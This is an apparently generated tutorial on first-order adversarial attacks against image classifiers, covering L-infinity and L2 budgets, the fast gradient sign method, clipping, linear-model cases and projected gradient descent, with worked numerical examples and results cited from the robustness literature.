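# First-order adversarial attacks: L-infinity and L2 budgets, local linearity and input dimension

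## Adversarial perturbations, norm budgets and the input gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's prediction wrong. Researchers have studied these perturbations most closely in image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model confidently mislabel an image it had classified correctly. In a first-order attack, the attacker computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then shifts the pixels to increase the error. Despite more than a decade of work on defences, neural networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

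### The classifier and its loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers. A colour image has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), so d is 3,072 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, uses this format. For ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes in its usual version, d is 150,528 at the common resolution of 224 by 224. Each value typically lies between 0 and 1, and an 8-bit file stores it in steps of 1/255.

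The network converts the d numbers into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits of an image x. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

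A loss function compares this output with the true label y. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probability of the true class falls to 0.41, the loss rises to 0.90, and the network predicts the second class. The loss can also rise while the predicted class stays the same, so an attacker who increases the loss still has to check whether the prediction has changed.

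Training differentiates this loss with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, while the image stays fixed, and then moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels instead. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), which consists of d numbers, one for each input value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Several works treat this gradient as central to the subject, including *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes using a model's differentiability in its inputs as the most common and empirically effective way to estimate the loss under attack.

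Backpropagation computes the input gradient as well as the weight gradient. It applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers, and one more application at the first layer gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels. A single forward and backward pass therefore yields all d of these derivatives. An attacker without backpropagation could change one input value slightly at a time and rerun the network, but for a CIFAR-10 image that would take 3,072 extra runs per gradient.

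### From constrained optimisation to the panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a slower method to find the perturbations that made the subject famous. For an image x, they looked for the change r of least Euclidean length such that the network assigns x + r to a chosen target class and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Because the exact problem is hard, they instead minimised a constant c times the size of r, plus the loss on the target class. For each trial value of c they ran L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser that needs many gradient evaluations, and they searched over c for a solution that the network assigned to the target class.

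Szegedy and colleagues' procedure worked on every network and every sample they tried. For AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, they produced images that look unaltered but that the network labels "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 over 64 examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network with two hidden layers misclassified every training digit after an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as strong, caused errors on only 5% of digits. The smaller distortion caused more errors because of its direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks violate the common assumption that an image very close to a correctly classified one will get the same label.

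A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long optimisation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the input gradient once. In their well-known example, GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. The attack then shifts every input value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and the network labels the result a gibbon. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the coloured static printed between the two panda images is an amplified version of the perturbation, which is invisible at its true strength.

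Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen outcome, whereas the gradient sign method limits the size of the change and is designed to increase the loss as much as possible within that limit. Most later work also limits the size of the change, which requires a definition of size.

### Norms and budgets

A norm assigns a single length to a list of changes. If the three pixels of an image change by 0.02, −0.03 and 0.06, the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.06. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.07. The budget ε (epsilon) is the largest length that a perturbation δ may have.

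The choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. In a three-pixel image, an L-infinity budget of 0.06 allows every pixel to change by 0.06. That change has an L2 length of about 0.10, so an L2 budget of 0.07 rules it out. The L2 budget does allow a change of 0.07 to a single pixel, which exceeds the L-infinity budget. The images within the L-infinity budget form a cube around the original, and those within the L2 budget form a sphere. The set is called a "ball" whatever the norm.

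*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust classifiers using thresholds already established in the literature. On CIFAR-10 the budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, about 3% of each value's brightness range, or 0.5 in L2. On ImageNet it is 4/255 in L-infinity. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3/255, but the attacker may also use it all on one value, changing that value by half its range.

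A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and so can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or has even less access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends white-box tests because a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, a principle taken from cryptography. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss on the true class. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss on that class instead. For example, someone disguising malware needs the filter to label a malicious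 program harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious.

### Why norms, and what they miss

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm by the precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond differently to two inputs when every value differs by less than that. The limit applies to each value separately, which is what L-infinity measures. This is a good argument for the norm, but it does not justify the customary budgets, since 8/255 is eight steps of the file format and any image viewer preserves them. For MNIST the same paper used ε = 0.25 on the different grounds that the digits are essentially ink or no ink and people read the perturbed ones without difficulty. Budgets on this scale depend on the claim that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, which Croce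 and colleagues state as the criterion behind their thresholds.

Norm balls are also convenient. An attacker whose step leaves the ball can return to it with almost no computation, by clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε for L-infinity, or by shrinking the whole change to length ε for L2. The attacker's goal becomes a single formula, to maximise the loss over the ball, which different groups can apply to different networks and compare results. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so attacks find only some of the perturbations that exist. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's real robustness.

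Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in these norms. They also reproduce a set of images at exactly the same L2 distance from an original, some nearly identical to it and some badly damaged. Changing ε cannot fix this, because the problem is the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked people to rate how faithful adversarial images look and concluded that the norms do not correlate with human judgement.

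Tests at the usual budgets give mixed results. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to spot perturbed images and found that they almost always missed the weakest perturbations but noticed stronger ones with some consistency. A noticeable change doesn't weaken the case for norms as long as the object remains recognisable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that sometimes it does not. In a small study, they showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network within 8/255, and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked data. Their network had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images). This probably matters, because they cite earlier work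 in which people were more easily fooled by perturbations made against such networks. An attack fools an ordinary network long before it has to change anything a person would use to recognise the object.

Some researchers have tried to replace the norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets the budget with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images and agrees fairly well with human ratings of similarity. But the allowed set then depends on another network and loses the simple geometry that makes clipping and rescaling possible.

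Gilmer and colleagues also questioned the security motivation. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead.

Defenders of the norm-bounded threat model usually concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the model "highly limited" and agree that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that a network that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules. They also argue that worst-case tests are useful even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search can find it. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and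 colleagues (2025) similarly describe small-norm robustness as a "toy" problem that is necessary but not sufficient for real robustness, and note that it remains largely unsolved.

The reply seems right for ordinary networks. If a network relabels a panda as a gibbon after a change of one brightness step per pixel, it has clearly made an error, however poorly the norm reflects human vision. The reply weakens as networks improve, because it assumes that the correct answer is the same everywhere in the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this assumption fails for about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. A network that kept the original labels for those images would disagree with human observers.

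## The best single step under an L-infinity or L2 budget

Because the exact maximum of the loss within a budget is too hard to compute for a deep network, a first-order attack maximises an approximation instead. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line estimate based on the input gradient at x:

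L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient and g·δ is the dot product, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all d input values. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as the budget permits. This product, called the gain, is the first-order estimate of the rise in the loss.

### Maximising the gain

An L-infinity budget limits each input value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term gᵢδᵢ on its own. Since δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, the term cannot exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ is ε for a positive derivative and −ε for a negative one. Doing this for every input value gives

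δ = ε·sign(g), with gain ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. This step is the fast gradient sign method. The size of a derivative has no effect on it: a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 10. If a derivative is exactly zero, every allowed change gives the same gain, and Lyu and colleagues leave that pixel alone by setting sign(0) to 0. In a targeted attack, g is the gradient of the loss on the target class, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

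An L2 budget ties the pixels together, because a larger change to one leaves less for the others. The dot product equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. The cosine is at most 1, so the gain is at most ε‖g‖₂ (this is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The attacker reaches that limit by moving in the direction of the gradient and using the full length:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂

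Under an L2 budget, the best step changes each pixel in proportion to its derivative. The L2 norm squares each change, so increasing a change by a fixed amount uses more of the budget when the change is already large. The best step therefore makes small changes to pixels with small derivatives, instead of using the whole budget on the pixel with the largest derivative.

Both results are cases of the rule that the best gain under any norm is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The rule follows from the definition in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), where the dual norm of g is the largest value of g·v over all vectors v of length at most 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) states the rule in this form and explains that the dual norm appears because the attacker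 adjusts each change to its derivative. The terms therefore add up, whereas under random noise they would largely cancel.

For the Lp norm, the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute changes, the dual is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is therefore its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general case with Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy-Schwarz to other pairs of norms. Lyu and colleagues give the step itself:

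δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / Q)^(1/(p−1)), where Q is the Lq norm of g

The exponent controls how strongly the step depends on the sizes of the derivatives. For p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the change to each pixel is proportional to its derivative. As p grows towards infinity the exponent falls to 0, and the step depends only on the signs of the derivatives. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest absolute derivative. If several pixels tie for the largest, any division of the budget among them is equally good, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

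### Comparing the cube and the ball

For an input with four values and the gradient g = (4, −3, 0, 0), the sign step under an L-infinity budget of 0.1 is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), and its gain is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The perturbations allowed by this budget form a four-dimensional cube whose corners have an L2 length of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2. If the attacker can instead use any perturbation with an L2 length up to 0.2, the best step is 0.2 × g/5 = (0.16, −0.12, 0, 0), since the gradient has an L2 length of 5. The gain is then 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0.

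The L2 attacker does better because the last two values don't affect the loss, so it can use its whole budget on the first two. It changes the first value by 0.16, well outside the L-infinity cube. The L-infinity attacker can't transfer the allowance for the last two values to the first two.

With g = (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, −2.5), the gradient also has length 5, so the L2 gain is again 1.0. But the absolute derivatives now sum to 10, so the L-infinity gain rises to 1.0 as well. Both attackers take the same step, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

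The gap closes because of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Applied to the absolute derivatives and a list of d ones, it gives ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂, with equality only when all the derivatives have the same size. If the L2 budget equals the distance from the cube's centre to a corner, ε√d, the L-infinity gain is a fraction ‖g‖₁/(√d · ‖g‖₂) of the L2 gain. The fraction is 0.7 for the first gradient and 1 for the second. This fraction is also the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of the best corner. For a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.8 when d is large, so discarding the sizes of the derivatives loses about a fifth of the gain.

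Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend matching budgets in this way when comparing norms, so that the budgets correspond to the same typical change per pixel. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, do not match. The corners of the L-infinity cube lie more than three times the L2 budget from its center. A point drawn uniformly from the cube typically lies at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from the center, so nearly all of the cube is outside the L2 ball. Part of the ball is also outside the cube, because the L2 budget allows large changes to single values.

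Which of these two budgets gives the larger gain depends on the gradient. The L-infinity gain is larger when ‖g‖₁ is more than 16 times ‖g‖₂. Suppose that k of the 3,072 derivatives are equal in size and the rest are zero. Then ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √k, and the L-infinity attack gains more once k exceeds about 254, or 8% of the input values. For a bell-curve gradient it gains about 2.8 times as much. A network's lower accuracy under the 8/255 attack than under the 0.5 attack may therefore reflect nothing more than the sizes of the two budgets. (The way the gain itself grows with the number of inputs is a separate matter.)

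Huang and colleagues compared the two steps at equal L2 length on MNIST. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 99.1% validation accuracy and then perturbed the validation digits by lengths of up to 4.0. The L2 gradient step reduced accuracy significantly more than the sign step did. The derivation predicts this, because at a fixed L2 length no direction has a higher first-order gain than the gradient. The result is therefore better evidence for the linear approximation than for a ranking of the attacks. If Huang and colleagues had fixed the largest change per pixel instead, the approximation would have predicted a larger effect from the sign step.

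Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) reported a larger difference in *DeepFool*, which calls for similar caution. They measured how long a perturbation had to be, relative to the length of the image, to fool a network. On GoogLeNet the fast gradient sign method needed 0.047 and their own method 0.0019, about 25 times less. But their method minimises L2 length, takes several steps and adapts the size to each image. For the sign method they used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, and then measured the result in L2. The use of signs is therefore only one of several reasons for the 25-fold difference. Carlini and Wagner stress that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the sign method primarily for speed.

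The L2 step also preserves information that a person can sometimes read. Lyu and colleagues computed it for a small network trained on MNIST. At length 1 the digits looked almost unchanged, but at length 10 a 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, and a 3 became an 8. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the sign step for a linear model that separates 3s from 7s, and remarked that a person would not connect the pattern with either digit. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the sign step does give irrelevant pixels the same weight as the strokes.

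### Clipping to the valid pixel range

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Attackers usually ensure this by clipping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. For a linear loss, the sign step is still optimal after clipping, but clipping can make the L2 step suboptimal.

An L-infinity budget and the pixel range both restrict each pixel separately. Together they leave an interval of allowed changes for each pixel, and gᵢδᵢ is largest at one end of it. The clipped sign step moves every pixel to that end. In the first example above, suppose that the first pixel starts at 0.95, so it can rise by only 0.05, and that the second pixel has room to fall. The clipped step is then (0.05, −0.1, 0, 0). Its gain is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and no other allowed perturbation has a higher gain.

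The L2 step would have raised the same pixel by 0.16. Clipping reduces the step to (0.05, −0.12, 0, 0), with a length of 0.13 and a gain of 0.56. This leaves part of the 0.2 budget unused. If the attacker lowers the second pixel by 0.194 instead of 0.12, the length returns to 0.2 and the gain rises to 0.78.

Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact way to recover the unused part. They multiply the perturbation by a factor η before clipping and choose η so that the clipped result has length ε. A larger η also causes more clipping, so earlier software searched for the factor by trial. They observed that the squared length after clipping is a piecewise linear function of η², because each pixel's contribution rises linearly with η² until the pixel reaches 0 or 1, and then stays constant. Sorting the pixels by the value of η at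 which they reach this limit gives all the segments of the function, from which the right η can be computed directly.

Rauber and Bethge describe rescaling before clipping for noise perturbations, but applied to the gradient it also gives the best L2 step for a linear loss. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the optimal change to each pixel is its derivative times a constant shared by all pixels, cut off where the pixel reaches the end of its range, and this is the change that rescaling before clipping produces.

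The effect of clipping depends on the images. *SparseFool* (2018) argues that clipping has little effect on L2 and L-infinity attacks, because they change almost every pixel by a small amount and few pixels leave the valid range. For an L1 attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, clipping reduced the share of images that fooled the network to 13%. The argument is convincing for photographs and budgets like 8/255, but weaker for MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and the usual budgets are much larger. A pixel at 0 cannot go lower, so the sign step does not change it when the derivative is negative.

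### Linear classifiers, where the step is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, the step that is best for the approximation is also best for the true loss. The label y is 1 or −1, and the score is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The classifier predicts the sign of the score. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly y(w·δ), since a linear function has no higher-order terms. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker lowers the margin most with δ = −yε·sign(w), which reduces it by ε‖w‖₁. Under an L2 budget ε, the best step is δ = −yε·w/‖w‖₂, which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

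The distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, follows at once. The attacker reaches the boundary when ε times the dual norm of w equals the margin, so the distance is

|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

The L2 distance to the boundary is the perpendicular distance from a point to a plane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive it by projecting the image onto the boundary, and use Hölder's inequality for the other norms. Suppose w = (4, −3, 0, 0) and a correctly classified input has a score of 0.8. Its distance to the boundary is 0.8/7 ≈ 0.114 in L-infinity and 0.8/5 = 0.16 in L2. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is too small to change the label, while an L2 budget of 0.2 is enough.

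Logistic regression trains such a classifier with the loss ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z). This function always increases with z, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Substituting the lowered margin gives the worst-case loss under an L-infinity budget:

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a different formula, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which multiplies the ε term by y. This is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1 it gives ζ(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁), which is lower than the loss without any attack. The error arises because they state in their derivation that the gradient has the sign of −w, but for y = −1 it has the sign of w. This doesn't affect the attack itself, which computes the gradient with the correct label. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) derive the general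 form for any decreasing convex loss of the margin, using a weighted version of the L2 norm. In their formula, the label multiplies the score but not the ε term.

Under the correct formula, an attack lowers every margin by the same amount. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes training a linear model on attacked inputs as translating the data relative to the loss, whereas weight decay (a penalty on large weights) rescales the loss. How much the shift raises the loss depends on the original margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the loss on an input with a margin of 8 rises from 0.0003 to 0.0025, which is still negligible. On an input with a margin of 1, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31 and the predicted label changes.

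This step is the worst perturbation within the budget, but the gradient gives only an approximate increase in loss because ζ is curved. For the input with a score of 0.8, an L-infinity step of 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.1 and raises the logistic loss by 0.27, compared with the gradient estimate of 0.22.

With three or more classes, even the step can be wrong, because the gradient of the loss mixes the weights of all the classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Let one input value have a weight of 0 for the first class, 10 for the second and −25 for the third. The second class has a probability of 0.245 and the third 0.090, so the derivative of the loss is 0.245 × 10 − 0.090 × 25, or about 0.2. Because this is positive, the sign method raises the input value by 0.1 under a budget of 0.1. The logits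 become 2, 2 and −2.5, so the first two classes tie and the loss is 0.70. Lowering the value by 0.1 would have given logits of 2, 0 and 2.5, with a loss of 1.02 and a clear misclassification.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the distance to each wrong class separately, dividing the gap between the two scores by the dual norm of the difference in their weights. In the example, the distances are 1/10 = 0.1 for the second class and 2/25 = 0.08 for the third, so the attacker chooses the third. The smallest distance is exact for linear scores, but for a network, where gradients replace the weights, it is only an estimate. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives this estimate from the same linear approximation.

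Huang and colleagues tried a version of this on the output probabilities of their MNIST network. It was consistently but only slightly more effective than the ordinary L2 step on the loss. It needs a gradient for every class, which takes ten times as much computation on MNIST, so they used the ordinary step to generate perturbed inputs for training.

### The first results with the sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the two-class linear case, training logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the digits before the attack and 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25. Because the step is exact for a linear model, no L-infinity attack of that size could cause a higher error rate (if the perturbed pixels may leave the valid range). This means 99% of the digits were either misclassified already or had a score within 0.25 × ‖w‖₁ of zero. The perturbation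 is the same for every 3, and its exact opposite for every 7, because the gradient is always a multiple of w.

They then attacked several other models. Softmax regression is the linear classifier for more than two classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The MP-DBM is a generative model, so it also learns the distribution of the images. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points.

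| Model | Images | ε | Error after one sign step | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

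These figures mattered in 2014 because the attack took so little computation. Szegedy and his co-authors had needed to run an iterative optimiser for each image, whereas a single gradient per image now produced errors on most of a test set, usually with high confidence. The RBF network was the exception, misclassifying about half of the images but almost never with high confidence. Combining networks hardly helped, as an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 87.9% of the images when the attack used the gradient of only one of them.

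The budgets are large by later standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range for every pixel, and a full sign step of that size has an L2 length of 7. For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their ε of 0.1 is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the brightness range, so it is not directly comparable with the 8/255 of current benchmarks.

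The maxout network's lower error rate, 89.4% against 99.9% for softmax regression, does not show that it is more robust. The sign step is the best step only for the linear approximation of the loss, and a maxout network's loss departs from that approximation as the input moves. Some of the 10.6% of digits that the network still classified correctly may have adversarial perturbations within the same budget that a single step using the original gradient does not reach.

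## Gradient attacks that take many steps

The input gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point. In a neural network, this slope changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it halfway to the budget's limit. Most gradient attacks therefore take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue from there.

### A small example

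Take an input with two values, and let a and b be the changes to them in units of the L-infinity budget, so that both must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose these changes raise the loss by

2a + b − 3ab

At the start the gradient is (2, 1), so the sign method moves to (1, 1). The linear estimate of the gain is 3, but the true gain is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The full step overshoots, because the loss rises by 0.75 up to (0.5, 0.5) and then falls back to its original value at (1, 1).

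An attacker who takes half the step stops at (0.5, 0.5) and recomputes the gradient. The gradient is (2 − 3b, 1 − 3a), which equals (0.5, −0.5) at this point. The second half-step therefore raises a and lowers b, ending at (1, 0) with a rise of 2. The third would take a to 1.5, outside the budget, so the attacker sets a back to 1. The same half-step lowers b to −0.5, and the rise reaches 3. The fourth half-step ends at (1, −1) with a rise of 4, the highest value in the square.

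Starting from a different point can change where the attack ends. At (−0.5, 0.8) the gradient is (−0.4, 2.5), and one half-step, cut back to the budget, ends at (−1, 1) with a rise of 2. Every further step from there points out of the square, so the attacker stays at a local maximum half as high as the best one. The original gradient gives an estimated gain of −1 at this point, so an attacker relying on that estimate would also have ruled it out.

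### Projected gradient descent

The standard many-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation, although an untargeted attacker climbs. For an image x, a budget ε and a step size α, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current image and add α·sign(g) for an L-infinity budget, or α·g/‖g‖₂ for an L2 budget. These are the best single steps, with α in place of ε.
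3. Project the result back into the budget. With δ as the total change from x, clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε for L-infinity. For L2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if it is longer than ε, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Clip every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.

The attacker stops after a fixed number of steps and checks the model's predicted label. Clipping pixels to between 0 and 1 can't push the change back over the budget, because the original pixels are already in that range and clipping never makes a change larger. Under an L2 budget, clipping may leave some of the budget unused, as it may in a single-step attack.

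In the example above, with an L2 budget of 1, one full step reaches (0.89, 0.45) and gives a rise of 1.04. Two half-steps reach (0.93, 0.10) and give a rise of 1.68. A third half-step lands at (1.28, −0.26), which has length 1.30, so the projection shrinks both entries by the same factor to (0.98, −0.20), where the rise is 2.35. The L-infinity projection changed only the entry that was too large.

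Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as the fast gradient sign method. If the step size α times the number of steps is less than the budget ε, the attacker may never reach the edge of the ball. If α is large, the attacker can jump back and forth across a maximum of the loss inside the ball, because neither the L-infinity sign step nor the normalized L2 step gets shorter as the gradient shrinks.

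### The first iterative attack on ImageNet

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the L-infinity version without a random start, under the name "basic iterative method". The attack changed each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by 1 per step. For a budget of ε, the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for 16. This is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget, with a few steps left over for corrections.

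"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. The one-step attack halved accuracy at the smallest budget tested, 2/255. Accuracy barely changed as the budget rose to 32/255, then fell slowly towards zero at budgets so large that the perturbation hid the image from people as well. The iterative method caused more errors than the one-step attack at budgets below 48/255.

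The plateau is consistent with overshooting. A budget of 32/255 allows every perturbation that a budget of 2/255 allows, so the best attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. A single full-length step has no such guarantee, because it always goes to a corner of the larger cube.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, so they targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability and took steps that reduced the loss for that class. The network then misclassified most images, even at fairly small budgets.

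### 100,000 random starts

An attacker who finds one local maximum of the loss doesn't know whether a much higher one exists. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around the same image and recording the final loss of each run. They did this for a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

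For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without extreme outliers, but the runs ended in different places. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were near 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points, so these were separate maxima of similar height. Some perturbations even had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, like the point (−1, 1) in the example.

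Mądry and colleagues concluded that the attacker's problem is tractable in practice. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a scheme only has to resist attackers with limited computing power.

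The table gives the accuracy, under several attacks, of two networks trained against PGD. The CIFAR-10 network was attacked at 8/255 and the MNIST network at 0.3.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| One sign step | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | not reported |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported |
| PGD, 40 steps | not reported | 93.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | not reported | 90.4% |
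| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | not reported | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, an evaluation that used only the single-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy by ten points. The MNIST results qualify the finding about random starts, because twenty restarts lowered accuracy by almost three points. Small differences in the final loss therefore still determine whether the network classifies some images correctly.

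Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where PGD does not find them. The restart experiment cannot show whether they do, because it compares PGD runs only with other PGD runs. It also used only the cross-entropy loss, and the strongest evidence against the conjecture came from attacks that used other losses.

### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

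An attacker can look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and his co-authors did, instead of fixing a budget. One run per image gives an accuracy for every budget, because the network fails on an image at budget ε if the attacker has found a perturbation no longer than ε.

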